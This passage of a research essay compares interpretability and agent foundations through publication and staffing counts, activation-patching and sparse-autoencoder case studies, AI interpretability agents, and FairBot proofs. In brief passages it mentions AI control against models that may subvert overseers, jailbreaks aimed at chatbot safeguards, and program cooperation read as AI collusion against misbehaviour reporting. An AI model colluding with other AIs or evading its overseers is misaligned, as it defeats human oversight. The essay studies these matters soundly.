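| Safety papers at the three conferences | 26 | 744 |
| Implied interpretability papers | about 15 | about 242 |
| Implied agent foundations papers | about 5 | about 4 |

The calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes two datasets with different definitions. The figure of 15 is probably too high, since robustness was the largest subdomain in the conference dataset in 2020, so interpretability has probably grown by even more than the table suggests. Agent foundations seems to have published about as many conference papers in 2025 as in 2020, while the research around it multiplied. Its total of 27 over eight years averages between three and four a year.

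The smaller total is much more sensitive to mistakes by the language model. If the model wrongly gave the agent foundations label to 1% of the other safety papers, it would add about 23 false entries, nearly as many as the whole count. The interpretability total includes work that is not mechanistic, but it leaves out research on explainable AI, an older name for much the same goal, which the dataset puts in a separate class outside safety. The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability could therefore be higher or lower than 657.

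Conference counts also leave out forum posts, workshop papers and preprints that nobody submitted, so a low count is weak evidence that a field has stalled. Agent foundations researchers publish much of their work on two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Conference counts can also miss much of the research on AI control, where researchers design ways to get useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers. The dataset has only nine papers on control in eight years, a third as many as on agent foundations, yet Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year.

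### Estimates by research agenda

Arb Research tried to cover both papers and forum posts. Its reviewers searched for work from December 2024 to November 2025, grouped it into research agendas and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on most of them. They describe the review as shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

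| Agenda | Arb Research's heading | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Interpretability | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Interpretability | 50–100 | 44 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Interpretability | 20–40 | 9 |
| Agent foundations | Theory | no estimate | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | Theory | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Theory | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | 3 | 6 |
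| Heuristic explanations | Theory | 1–10 | 5 |

Reverse engineering means splitting a network into parts and working out what each one computes, which is close to the strict meaning of mechanistic interpretability. Sparse coding breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features that people may be able to name. Three of the theory agendas are close to agent foundations. Natural abstractions is a theory of how minds form concepts, tiling agents concerns AI systems that modify themselves without losing their goals, and the learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that would define what it means for two of them to be aligned. Heuristic explanations is the Alignment Research Center's current work.

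The estimates for all fourteen interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs. *Methodology*, the review's account of how it was made, explains that the same people can appear under several agendas, so this total is not a headcount. Interpretability still has more FTEs in a safer comparison, between its lowest plausible figure and the highest for theory. Reverse engineering alone has at least 100 FTEs, while the eight theory agendas with estimates have at most 73 between them, even if nobody appears twice. The theory figure leaves out the agent foundations entry itself, but only eight people were at active agent foundations groups in the September survey.

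Including forum posts seems to narrow the gap in output. The review lists about 200 pieces of work under interpretability and 30 under agent foundations and the three agendas close to it, a ratio of about seven to one, compared with twenty-four to one at the conferences. But the reviewers chose examples for each agenda and did not try to list everything, so a small agenda may look more productive than it is. The review is also biased the other way because, according to *Methodology*, it mostly covers legible work on legible problems, meaning things that somebody could already write a paper about. It would rarely include the unfinished definitions and private notes that are a normal part of conceptual research.

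Successive editions of the review don't measure growth reliably. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers say this was partly because they looked harder. They put the field's growth at around 20% a year, and at that rate 200 links would have become only about 290 by 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also gives FTE estimates, but the reviewers rearranged their categories for the next edition, so an agenda's staff count may have changed only because its boundaries did.

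### Where ELK appears

Neither the September survey nor the conference dataset has a category for ELK. The survey's closest entry is the Alignment Research Center, with four FTEs, but that organisation has moved on from the version of ELK its report first posed. Arb Research lists extracting latent knowledge under interpretability and names Paul Christiano among the people associated with the work.

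Its estimate of 20 to 40 FTEs is five to ten times the staff of the organisation that made the problem famous, so ELK did grow in the number of people interested in it. But most of the work in that entry is a search, usually by experiment, for signs of a model's beliefs inside the model. Few people still look for counterexamples as Christiano and colleagues did. Whether ELK failed to grow or was absorbed by interpretability therefore depends on whether the name refers to the question or to the original method.

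### Size and critical mass

These counts show that interpretability is a large field, but not that it would keep growing without special subsidy. They don't measure how many newcomers each mentor trains, how many of those newcomers stay, or how many mentors leave, so the evidence about growth has to be indirect.

To identify who supports the research, the conference dataset includes a text search of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 retrievable papers did, or about 16%. The number of connected papers had increased thirtyfold, while the number without a connection had risen from 4 to 804.

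The search missed some connections (its makers estimate about 10% of affiliations), but correcting for this would barely change the results. The list also includes AI companies such as Google DeepMind, so a connection does not imply charitable support. Open Philanthropy, by far the most often credited charitable funder, is acknowledged in 120 of roughly 2,300 papers across all years.

These figures cover all safety research, including work on robustness and safeguards that companies want for their own reasons. Interpretability made up 28% of safety papers across all years. If that share held in 2026, about 270 of the 954 papers were on interpretability. Even if all 150 connected papers were among them, about 120 would have come from outside the tracked organisations and funders.

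That is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that interpretability could survive without its original funders. Some authors may have had grants the search missed, and others were doing similar research before the newer label became popular.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built with a language model, and reports its author's impression that most of them were written to advance academic careers and do little to make AI safer. The author means this as a criticism. But if the impression is right, the field no longer needs its members to care about making AI safer, so it is more likely to continue after its subsidies end.

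Commercial funding supports the same conclusion. More than half of the 122 interpretability FTEs in the September survey are at Anthropic or Goodfire, which have private investors. Those investors could lose interest too, but the size of the field is not why they fund research.

A line of research that becomes popular enough may stop being counted as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives the example of training AI systems on human ratings of their answers, which began as a safety topic and became standard practice across the industry. Papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. If companies came to use interpretability as routinely, a count of safety papers would start to understate the amount of interpretability research.

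Agent foundations appears to have depended on a few supporters. Before MIRI closed its technical programme, it employed 10 of the 18 agent foundations FTEs at the organisations in the survey, so the closure removed more than half of the field's listed posts. Some of the researchers carried on, and Arb Research still lists Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly of MIRI, as active. But the other groups in the survey are too small to have replaced the lost posts.

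Agent foundations is therefore probably below its critical mass, if it has one. The counts don't show whether the field would start growing with another twenty researchers or would shrink at any size.

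## How a mechanistic interpretability project is tested and divided

To see what a newcomer to interpretability does all day, and how soon they find out whether they are doing it well, it helps to look at a project that later researchers have repeated, extended and criticised. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification.

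Wang and colleagues chose this task because it occurs in real English and follows a simple rule, which is to pick whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. GPT-2 small is a small model by today's standards, but it assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences. They wanted to know which parts of the model produced this behavior, and how.

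### Attention heads and activation patching

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These numbers pass through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A head's attention pattern shows which earlier tokens it reads from and how strongly. The model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last token, so some of its 144 heads must have moved the right name, or information that helps identify it, to that position.

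The model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If the logit for "Mary" is *d* higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" e^*d* times the probability of "John". The average difference across the test sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

Looking at attention patterns is not enough to explain this, because a head could read from "Mary" without affecting the answer. Researchers therefore intervene. In activation patching, they run the model on one sentence but replace the output of one part with what that part produced on another sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

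1. In the clean run, the model reads "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so the right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher gives one head its saved output from the clean run.

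Writing LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores is

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | LD | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.0 | 10.0 | +4.0 | 100% |
| Corrupted | 10.0 | 14.0 | −4.0 | 0% |
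| Head A patched | 13.0 | 11.0 | +2.0 | 75% |
| Head B patched | 10.1 | 13.9 | −3.8 | 2.5% |
| Head C patched | 9.5 | 14.5 | −5.0 | −12.5% |

Head A carries much of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Head B hardly matters, and head C makes the model less likely to give the right answer.

A researcher can also do the reverse and put corrupted outputs into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a part shows whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while breaking it shows whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking only one changes nothing, and a careless researcher would conclude that neither matters. If the job needs both heads, restoring only one changes nothing.

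### Tracing the circuit

Wang and colleagues mostly used a more precise version called path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination. They replaced that signal with one from a sentence containing three unrelated names and measured how much the logit difference fell. They began at the output and worked backwards.

Three heads in the later layers had a strong positive effect on the answer. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object, "Mary" in the example. The team suspected that these heads, which it called name movers, copy whatever name they attend to, so it calculated what each would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

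The team then investigated why the name movers read from "Mary" and not from "John". Using path patching, they traced this to four earlier heads. When they disrupted the signals from these heads, the name movers attended more to "John", so the four heads normally reduce that attention. They get their information from the second "John", where even earlier heads have recorded that the name appeared before and its previous position. The circuit therefore finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other name.

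To check that they had found all the name movers, the team disabled all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that had not been doing this job took over. Two more heads consistently lowered the right answer's logit, perhaps because hedging reduces the training loss when the model is wrong. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven classes.

### How complete the explanation was

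Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by disabling every head outside it, a test they call faithfulness. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average output on sentences with unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the clues to the answer. Setting the outputs to zero instead could have disrupted the rest of the model. The circuit alone produced a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

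Faithfulness can't detect missing backups, so they added a test of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit and K any set of parts inside the circuit. If the circuit is complete, then removing K should do the same damage to both, and

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. The 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. The team tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gap stayed small. Then it built subsets one part at a time, each time choosing the part that widened the gap most. The worst gap was 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out, and the subsets that exposed them mixed heads from several classes in no pattern the team could interpret.

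A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the two heads that push against the correct answer, came within 0.1 of the full model. This made it more faithful than the full circuit, even though the team knew the missing heads were involved. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model works by spotting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John", the name already repeated, had no such effect. This is good evidence for part of the explanation, though they admit someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

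"Interpretability in the Wild" left the blocks of neurons almost entirely unexplained. Disabling any one block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task. The paper also could not explain why the four heads that steer the name movers read from the second "John".

### Why the feedback is quick and the work divides

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so running it on a 16-token sentence takes roughly 4 billion arithmetic operations. Patching all 144 heads on 500 sentences means 72,000 runs, or about 300 trillion operations, which an ordinary graphics processor can finish in around a minute. A researcher who has an idea about a head in the morning can test it several times by noon. The result can also contradict what the researcher expected, as when the circuit kept working without its name movers. A beginner could have discovered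 this as well as an expert, because the evidence came from running the model and did not depend on a colleague's opinion.

A whole project takes much longer than a single test. Wang and colleagues needed many rounds of patching, and larger models are slower to study. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a DeepMind study that took months to explain how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, does one task. But researchers on a long project still get frequent signs of whether they are making progress.

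The work also divides easily, because studying a different behaviour or model is a separate project. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six published circuits of this kind.

| Behaviour | Model | Parts in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads, without the 8 backups |
| Finding the indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
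| Choosing a larger number | GPT-2 small | 8 heads and 4 blocks of neurons |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads |
| Tracking what is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

None of these teams had to wait for another to finish. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied the same task in a language model that has no attention heads. It also adjusted the formula for the share restored, which would otherwise have given higher scores to patches that made the model's wrong answers more wrong. Four years after the original study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the same task. The reasons it gives are also what makes a project easy to start: the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, the model sometimes fails, and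 earlier findings are available for comparison.

Newcomers can also reuse existing models and code. The weights of all the models in the table are available to researchers, Wang and colleagues released their code, and the free software library TransformerLens, which introductory courses teach, has ready-made tools for patching. A supervisor can therefore mentor more students, for example by giving each of five students a different behaviour to study, because each student will know within days whether the experiments are working.

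Interpretability work is easy to divide among researchers, but their results are much harder to combine. An account of how GPT-2 small finds indirect objects and another of how it completes acronyms explain two of the countless things the model can do. Interpretability has no general method for combining such accounts, whereas cryptography had reductions. Some findings do carry over. Two of the seven classes of heads in the indirect object circuit, induction heads and previous token heads, were already known from earlier work. But induction heads normally help the model continue a repeated pattern, while in this circuit they help mark the position of a repeated name.

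### What a patching result establishes

The result of a patching experiment depends on choices that have little to do with the model, such as how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda searched for the indirect object circuit again, corrupting the sentence in two ways. One replaced a name with another name, and the other added random noise to the numbers that represent that name. When they measured the effect on the probability of the right answer, swapping names detected one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer them. Adding noise detected none of the name movers and two of the other four. Every head detected belonged to the published circuit, but each method gave a different and incomplete account of it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names, because noise can push the model into states it would never normally enter.

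Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt the researcher tested. For example, an earlier study had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as reading from the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. AI Frontiers reports that the group of parts DeepMind identified in Chinchilla performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

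Anyone can, in principle, fix these problems by testing more prompts. But because of them, a patching experiment clearly shows only whether a particular part of the model matters for a particular behaviour on the sentences tested.

### Sparse autoencoders and the wrong kind of score

Circuits of heads have a further limitation, because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, heads and neurons are not the natural units of a network. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. By 2024 the most popular solution was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. If *x* is the list of numbers at one token, the autoencoder learns directions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ such that

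x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where *b* is a constant and nearly all of the amounts *a* are zero at any one time. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept.

Researchers could quickly score an autoencoder on how accurately it rebuilt *x*, how few features it needed, and how well a language model could describe each feature. None of these scores shows whether the features are the ones used by the model being studied, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that most studies relied on such stand-ins and few compared autoencoders with simpler methods on a useful task.

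Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The simple method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model and learns the weights from labelled examples. The alternative probes could use only a few of an autoencoder's features. Smith and colleagues expected these to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

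They trained the probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, and tested them on 3,850 requests from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored above 0.999. Probes that used one autoencoder feature did not fit even the training examples well. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x* instead of *x* itself, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

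The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. Their features had helped the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and the team then removed this and similar clues that the linear probe might have relied on. Harmful intent may also be too vague a concept to match a few features. Smith and colleagues call the result disheartening but not decisive alone, and they gave it more weight because other groups had similar results. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler probes brought no consistent improvement. According to AI Frontiers, DeepMind decided in March 2025 to give this research lower priority. The team later changed its strategy more broadly, as its leader explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

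A second result cast doubt on the scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with the weights replaced by random numbers. A random network should contain no learned concepts. For each autoencoder, they took 100 features, had a language model write a description of each from examples, and tested whether the description could be used to distinguish correctly marked examples of the feature from incorrectly marked ones.

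In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. As a check, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. They suggest the trained and random networks scored similarly because random networks preserve patterns already present in the text. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

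Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find learned concepts in trained models. In the later layers of trained networks, but not random ones, features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger for small models. Still, an autoencoder could score highly without having found any learned concept. An older technique had failed a similar check. According to AI Frontiers, researchers in 2020 set layers of an image classifier to random values and found that the technique's maps of supposedly important pixels barely changed.

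Later evidence is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes autoencoders as a valuable tool and presents a new variety.

This episode suggests that fast feedback can attract researchers to a method sooner than it reveals the method's faults. Quick scores gave many people something to improve, whether or not the improvements helped anyone understand a model, and Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. But ordinary experiments then exposed the faults, much as attacks exposed weak ciphers, and researchers who had championed the method published the negative results themselves.

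### When AI agents run the experiments

If quick, checkable experiments make interpretability easy for students to join, they should also make it easy to automate. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls it a "dream problem" for AI research agents, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can test most claims by intervening on the model. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proposes hypotheses, tests them with a library of 32 methods and checks the results. In one case study, the system produced the kind of finding that was a large part of a research project in 2022. It looked for the attention heads that let a small Pythia model report what another person believes when the belief is false, and found that disabling a single head cut the model's accuracy from 86% to 34% but barely affected its handling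 of ordinary text.

It is harder to tell when such agents are right. Haklay and colleagues had an agent explain the parts of their six published circuits. It made 6,382 requests to its tools, about 14 for each part, and its explanations often matched those of the human experts. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the heads in the indirect object circuit and their roles from memory, without running anything. The agent still relied partly on its experiments, because it did much worse when the researchers scrambled most of the results. Even so, this famous circuit is no longer a good test, and newer models have probably read more of the literature.

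Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided this problem by using 84 small networks built to follow known programs. The best agent chose the correct label from five options for 79% of the networks' parts, but no agent's written descriptions scored above 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with a sensible hypothesis but tested it badly, with incomplete plans or faulty code. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, found a similar pattern in agents working with autoencoders. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but they often misread the measurements. More recent models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

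*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, by running the code as well as reading the reports. More than 90% failed at least one item on a reproducibility checklist. That is a strict standard, and many of the failures were software faults. Others were more serious, such as a project where the code that supposedly validated a circuit only checked whether its parts were on a list.

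Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each piece. At that rate, one person would need more than five working weeks to review a hundred projects, which agents could produce much faster. Tan argues that the bottleneck has already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Bai and colleagues built a reviewing agent that caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found, plus 51 they had missed, so part of the reviewing can be automated too. Tan adds that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent. If experienced researchers spend their time checking machines' work, automation could increase the field's output without increasing the number of newcomers they can train.

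More experiments also don't necessarily bring more understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that current tools for looking inside models give investigating agents no clear advantage, and that agents can also work from a model's behaviour alone. To assess whether findings generalised, Bai and colleagues had to test them on new models, new data or related tasks. Tan notes that even human reviewers disagree about whether the method, the specific finding or only the broader idea has to work elsewhere. A patching experiment can show in a minute that one attention head matters for one kind of sentence, but the field has no comparably quick test of whether anyone understands the model. A researcher can therefore get excellent feedback every day for years without learning how close they are to understanding it.

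## How agent foundations research is tested and divided

Researchers in agent foundations usually have no model to run. They write a definition, then test it by trying to prove something about it and looking for cases where it gives an absurd answer. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) described programs that cooperate with each other where standard game theory predicts that they will not. The group developed the work at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, building on a theorem that Vladimir Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft.

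### Two programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each player's score depends on both choices.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you score one point more by defecting. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

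Now suppose the players are programs, and each can read the other's code before it chooses. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies therefore score 2 each, and no other program can take advantage of them. But CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically and differs only by a blank line. A more flexible program might simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations nest endlessly and neither program finishes.

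FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can be used to reason about programs and proofs because both are strings of symbols, and any string can be encoded as a number. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

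When FairBot plays another FairBot, both cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, so one might expect the proof search to be circular and both to defect.

### Why both programs cooperate

Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The two programs are identical, so A describes what both of them do. Let □A be the statement that a proof of A exists in Peano arithmetic.

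1. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if there is not. Here, that would be a proof of A, so A is true exactly when □A is true.
2. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, and the reasoning is simple enough to carry out in Peano arithmetic. There is therefore a proof in Peano arithmetic of "if □A, then A".
3. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever there is a proof of "if □A, then A", there is also a proof of A.
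4. A proof of A therefore exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Without the third step, it would also be consistent that no proof exists and both programs defect. Löb's theorem rules this out, but it looks like cheating because it seems to derive A from "If A is provable, then A is true", which sounds like a truism.

This truism is usually impossible to prove from inside the system. If A is "0 = 1", for example, a proof of "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would amount to a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. In FairBot's case, the statement is provable because the program's code makes it true, so the proof doesn't need to assume that Peano arithmetic is reliable.

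The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if there is a proof of S, then A", which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. Anyone who had a proof of S could check it and so prove that a proof of S exists. Combining that fact with S would give them a proof of A. By step 2, a proof of A guarantees that A is true, so if there is a proof of S, then A. This is S itself, so we have proved S. A proof of S therefore exists, and A follows.

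A similar argument works for FairBots written in different programming languages. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though it could score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

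### Checking a proof and checking a definition

This theorem was easy to check. Given Löb's theorem, the simplest proof takes two lines, which a logician can check in minutes, and two members of the team wrote a program that confirmed the paper's results. Unlike the result of a patching experiment, the theorem does not depend on a choice of test sentences, and even someone who thinks MIRI is wrong about AI has to accept it.

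Published proofs can still contain mistakes. The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch limited the search to proofs of a certain length and argued that two such FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. A version of the paper appeared in a logic journal in 2019. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine reports that an AI model found a gap in the published proof seven years later, in July 2026. Once the gap was found, there was a definite fault to repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, software that checks every step, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

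A proof cannot show whether FairBot resembles any AI that people will build. Barasz and colleagues called their own setup "notably artificial", mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code. They presented the theorems as evidence that a better theory of decisions is possible, not that it is practical. Duclaux and colleagues also consider full transparency a strong assumption, since an AI may be able to question another system without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it. Even if two language models could read each other's weights, they would differ from FairBot because they do not choose their actions by searching for proofs in arithmetic.

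To make the theory more realistic, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only probabilities for which program it might be facing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that was stable and the amount that emerged as more successful programs became more common. Because the experiments tested this model of transparency on simple programs, they don't show how well it describes commercial AI systems.

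The two papers also differ on what the result is good for. Barasz and colleagues saw mutual cooperation as something rational agents should be able to achieve. Duclaux and colleagues use it to represent collusion, because some safety methods rely on one AI reporting another's misbehaviour, and two cooperating AIs could both stay silent. Whether cooperation is a benefit or a hazard depends on what the players' choices stand for. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on systems of several AI agents, repeats the FairBot derivation in an appendix, so other researchers find the theorem useful, but that is not evidence that it makes advanced AI safer.

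Sometimes the missing result is the right definition. Barasz and colleagues wanted to define which program plays best, but for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program, so no program can do best against every opponent. They found two further obstacles and left open whether any worthwhile definition of "best" exists.

Researchers can at least show that a definition is bad. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that may take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so would earn more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5. The second half of P would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true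 whenever its first part is false, and the agent did not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, which is also what makes FairBots cooperate, P is therefore provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5 when it could have had $10.

Such examples are the closest equivalent in agent foundations to the attacks that tested definitions in cryptography. They can eliminate a poor definition quickly, since nobody would defend an agent that prefers $5 to $10. But a definition that survives has passed only the tests its critics thought of. Cryptographers couldn't think of every test either, but thieves and rival governments were also looking for weaknesses in the systems people used.

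### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known later result had better support for its definition, but it still had not been tested against real AI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses how a reasoner should estimate the probability of a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory covers uncertainty about a hidden coin but not about an unfinished calculation. If one statement implies another, its rules require at least as much confidence in the second as in the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before working it out.

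Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Their criterion for good reasoning is, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. They found an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that anything meeting it has many other desirable properties. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, such a reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7.

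They also admitted that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Earlier researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, such as not being certain of anything without a proof. Many of these properties follow from one short criterion, which makes the criterion less likely to be arbitrary. But this evidence still depends on people's intuitions about good reasoning. The algorithm is also far too inefficient for practical use, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply, so researchers cannot easily compare it with other methods on a real task.

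### Why embedded agency is hard to divide

Agent foundations researchers can divide up the work of proving theorems more easily than the search for the right concepts. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller, and he can keep every possible version of the game in his head. Existing theories of rational choice describe him well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed boundary between herself and her surroundings, is too small to hold a complete model of the world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same material as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded.

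"Embedded Agency" divides the subject into four topics: how an embedded agent makes decisions, how it models a world larger than itself, how it can trust a more intelligent successor, and how it keeps its own parts from working against one another. But it says these are "not four separate problems". For example, Emmy, the paper's embedded agent, can improve herself only because she consists of parts that she can change. A sufficiently large world may also contain copies of her, making it unclear which effects count as results of her own action. A theory of how she makes decisions therefore depends on a theory of how she models the world. If a supervisor gave each topic to a different student, the students might produce four incompatible sets of definitions.

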